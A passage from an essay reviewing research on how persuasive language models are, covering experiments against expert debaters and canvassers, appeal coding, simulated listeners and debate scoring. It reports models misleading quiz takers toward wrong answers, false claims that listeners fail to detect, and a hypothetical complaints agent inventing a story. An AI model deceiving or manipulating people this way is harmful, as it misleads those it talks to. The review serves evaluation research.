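A listener's resistance could produce the first two results even if neither strategy had any effect. A model has little reason to suggest a petition to someone who still disagrees, and little to rebut when the listener agrees. Chen and colleagues warn that a listener's receptiveness may affect which strategies a model uses. They also compared conversations within the same model and prompt and got nearly identical results, which rules out differences between models as the explanation, but not between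 listeners.

### Debating champions against a faster typist

If people are persuaded by a large supply of claims, a model should have an advantage over even an expert human, who can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included random crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

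The AI persuaders, all of which had the information prompt, beat the crowd workers by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

The researchers then tried two ways to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view and what the AI would have written instead. They also limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' initial gap is 6.0 points here rather than 4.6.

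| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

Coaching added about one point to the debaters' persuasiveness, which could be due to chance. Restricting the AI had a much larger effect, cutting its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the restricted AI lasted as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so conversation length doesn't explain the difference.

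#### What happens to the counts

The restriction cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of conversations, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

This complicates the use of strategy profiles, which report rates. Multiplying words per message by the number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one. The unrestricted AI therefore made roughly 1.9 claims per 100 words, and the restricted AI made 3.4. An evaluator comparing these rates would have expected the restricted AI to be more persuasive, but it was about four points less persuasive.

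Raw counts explain more, but not everything. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better claims or done something else that a count doesn't measure.

Fact-checkable claims can also serve appeals other than logical ones. A coder would label "I've sold shirts for twelve years" as a credibility appeal, although someone could check it. Many of the details in a story are checkable too. The number of claims measures how much factual material a speaker supplies, whichever appeal it serves.

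The human persuaders' own accounts give little support to the idea that the type of appeal was decisive. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with randomly assigned prompts, because the persuaders chose their own strategies and people can misjudge which strategy they used.

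A feature of the text can be linked to persuasion in one setting but not in another. In an earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at steering people's answers in a quiz. They linked part of this advantage to its use of maximisers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that express extreme confidence. In the debating experiments, however, the AI used fewer maximisers than the humans and still won.

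#### Donations

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

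The researchers had told the AI to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, including how much it had stirred their emotions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on every mechanism. If so, evaluators can't rely on listeners to tell them which appeals a speaker used.

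Length can't explain every result in a model's favour. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals by GPT-4.5 and by people, with the same 280-character limit for both. Participants divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. The model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for posts by people with training in behavioural science. In a second study, the model's posts received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for posts by members of the public competing for a prize. Both leads are small, and none of the writers were professional fundraisers.

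Caffier and colleagues also asked participants how persuasive they found each post. The ratings correlated with donations at only 0.34 in the first study and 0.38 in the second. Participants had ten cents to split among six charities, which limits how high the correlation could be. Still, they often gave little in response to posts they had rated as persuasive, and a coder who judges how convincing a message sounds could likewise overestimate its effect on what people do.

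The effects on opinions mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Scoring each message for logos, pathos and ethos

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to rate their belief after every message, because ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show which message changed their belief. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, combines these ratings with coded appeals, which makes it the closest existing test of the kind of coding described here.

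In the main version, GPT-5 had four turns of up to 300 characters each to argue against the participant's view on a topic such as whether social media are making people stupid. GPT-5.1 then scored each message for logos, pathos and ethos from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant). Storytelling had no separate score, and a story told mainly to move the reader counted as pathos. Ethos covered only the speaker's credibility, so citing an expert counted only if it made the speaker look more trustworthy.

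Moore and colleagues averaged the scores over each conversation and fitted this equation:

belief change = β₀ + β_L × logos + β_P × pathos + β_E × ethos + β_B × initial belief

Scores for ethos, logos and pathos are in standard deviations, and belief runs from 0 to 1. Over 32 conversations, the coefficient for ethos was −0.097, so the listener's belief moved about 0.1 less in conversations that scored one standard deviation higher on ethos. The coefficients for logos (−0.091) and pathos (0.008) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

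A sample of 32 is very small for an equation with four predictors. The p-value for ethos was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with three appeals to test, there was a fair chance that one would pass by luck. The result looks less like a fluke because ethos also had a negative association in 750 dialogues from DebateGPT, an earlier collection of debates. Logos and pathos had no clear association there either.

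Even so, credibility appeals may not put people off, because GPT-5 might have mentioned credentials more often when a listener already doubted it. Moore and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory and correlational, but it does count against treating a high rate of credibility appeals as a sign of persuasive capacity.

Pathos gave a different result in a group of 84 conversations about a single topic. Listeners fell into two clusters. About half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly shifted back. Conversations with more pathos were more likely to be in the cluster that shifted (p = 0.043). The association might hold only for that topic, or only when listeners are sorted into two groups instead of measured by how much their views changed.

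The equation uses averages for the whole conversation, so it ignores the ratings after each message. A researcher could use them to check whether belief tended to change just after an emotional appeal, and whether GPT-5 started appealing to credentials after a listener's belief had stopped changing. With a few hundred conversations, these checks could separate some of the effects of an appeal from the circumstances that led the model to use it.

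### Listeners that are language models

Using a model as the listener would make large samples cheap, but the results are only as good as its resemblance to people.

Moore and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the proposition was true or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the listener moved 7.6 points further, on average, for this persuader than for GPT-5. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the listener moved 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 89 points for the repeated sentence.

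The choice of listener also changed the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared five current models with the repeated sentence:

| Simulated listener | Rank of the repeated sentence among six persuaders |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 2nd |
| Language model given a map of related beliefs | 1st |
| Bayesian network with a language model writing the replies | 6th |

A Bayesian network stores a probability for each of several related beliefs and updates them together by fixed rules. The listener using this network changed its beliefs less in response to repetition than to GPT-5, which is the desired result. An LLM judge scored its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for each of the two ordinary listeners.

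However, it isn't clear that the network predicts people much better. When Moore and colleagues started each listener from a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of similar people, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the other two. They call this a pilot result. They also didn't test the six persuaders on people, so nobody knows which of the three rankings is right.

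The network's designers gave each simulated listener a fixed weakness for logic, emotion or authority, and a message's strength depends on how well its appeals match that weakness. The listeners' responses therefore aren't evidence that appeals work, though such listeners can be useful for practice or training.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a different mismatch. They had language models act as the court in old criminal trials from London and report how likely the defendant was to be guilty as evidence came in. Without special instructions, large models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. People depart from that rule in systematic ways, for instance by staying too close to what they already thought. A simple formula for this is:

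new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief required by Bayes' rule

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, and the new evidence should raise it to 60%. If χ is 0.5, the juror reaches only 40%.

Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such formulas when the prompt included them. They also trained small models to persuade a variety of these simulated decision-makers. Those models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini is another language model, so this doesn't show that the training would help with people. An evaluator who simulates a stubborn seller must also choose χ, which partly determines how persuasive every model looks.

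### Sounding persuasive and winning the argument

Perhaps coders should judge the quality of the argument instead of counting appeals. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging quality. Its platform, PERSUASIO, runs debates under formal rules. A language model classifies each sentence as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason or conceding. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own.

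The researchers collected 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model ran alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could look up arguments in a database. The researchers made two rankings, one from the debates' wins and losses and the other from 9,702 judgements by 3,234 crowd workers, who read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

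Crowd workers ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student. In the ranking by wins, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two set-ups that crowd workers found most persuasive, GPT-4o and Grok 3 with agents and a database, fell to 13th and 14th. One student whom crowd workers had ranked last came tenth.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetorical polish and logical strength, but their measure of logic is questionable because each AI debater judged whether it had conceded. A model could therefore avoid losing by never conceding, however bad its arguments were, or lose a debate it was winning by readily granting a point. The second-ranked Mistral set-up had never debated a human. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the crowd workers agreed with one another only slightly (an alpha of 0.188), though rankings from different groups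 of workers were mostly similar.

Neither ranking measures whether the debaters changed anyone's beliefs, because the crowd workers judged a conversation between other people and the debaters defended positions the researchers had assigned. The study shows that two reasonable-sounding ways of grading the same debates can give very different results, and that readers favour the models. An LLM judge grading appeals for quality would probably agree more with the crowd workers than with the formal rules.

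### The case for coding anyway

A defender of coding can reply that an outcome score doesn't show why people were persuaded. Counting claims, which is a kind of transcript coding, helped explain the AI's 4.6-point lead over champion debaters. But the count was informative because the researchers had also restricted the AI's length and speed and found that the number of claims and the persuasion fell together. Without such an experiment, counting appeals in transcripts can suggest why people were persuaded but can't test that explanation.

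The defence is stronger for detecting manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Asking customers whether an agent treated them honestly would therefore miss most of its false claims, so someone has to check the transcript.

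For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the appeals worked. A company would want to know that its complaints agent invents a sick nephew even if no customer believes the story. To find such cases, a coder needs labels for false claims, threats and pressure as well as the four appeals.

Coding is also cheap. Kwon and colleagues paid about three cents per dispute, while the professional canvassers cost £140 an hour each. This makes coding a sensible way to decide which models, prompts and transcripts to study with more expensive methods, though a low price doesn't make coded appeals a good measure of persuasive capacity.

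### Would a seller give way?

These experiments on people covered political opinions, quiz answers, debate topics and small donations. None involved a dispute in which the listener had to give something up and could make demands in return. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the debaters in their study did, and that rapport and standing may matter more in face-to-face negotiation.

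There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in the jersey dispute. A survey participant loses nothing by changing an answer about housing policy, and the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus, but a seller who accepts the buyer's argument may have to pay $75. The seller also knows that the buyer wants the money and can give less weight to what the buyer writes.

A model also has fewer facts to draw on in a quarrel over one jersey than in a discussion of immigration, where it can find dozens of relevant facts the listener has never heard. Both sides of the quarrel have already seen most of what matters, and there probably aren't 37 true and useful claims to make. A model that tried to win by making many claims would soon repeat itself or make things up.

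The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing persuasion between parties with opposed interests. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, but on about half the questions the persuader was assigned to steer them to the wrong answer. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 46% of those questions and paid human persuaders on 35%. So a model can be more persuasive than people even when its success costs the listener money.

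However, the quiz takers didn't know which questions those were. The instructions said only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful. As the quiz went on, they became harder for Claude to mislead. Its overall lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because of the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently stuck to a correct answer against Claude's advice, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A seller in a dispute has reason to be suspicious from the first message, so a model's advantage might be small from the start.

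A seller may give in to a model without being convinced, because a bad review is expensive or because the argument is tiring and a model can keep writing for as long as it takes. A long, well-organised complaint may also suggest that the buyer would do well in a dispute with the card company. The appeals would then change the seller's estimate of what happens if the talks fail, rather than their view of who is right.

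An experiment could separate these possibilities. Hale and Gratch have already put a model in the buyer's role against human sellers. Researchers could keep that design, randomly assign the model to rely on one of the four appeals or to get no such instruction, and hold message length constant. They would record the deal and ask sellers privately, before and after the dispute, whether the buyer deserved a refund. Comparing the two answers would show whether sellers who paid had changed their minds or only given in.

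Such a study would have to be large. If about half the disputes end in a deal, detecting a ten-point difference in the settlement rate between two groups takes roughly 400 disputes in each. Five groups would need about 2,000 disputes, roughly as many as KODIS contains. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many.
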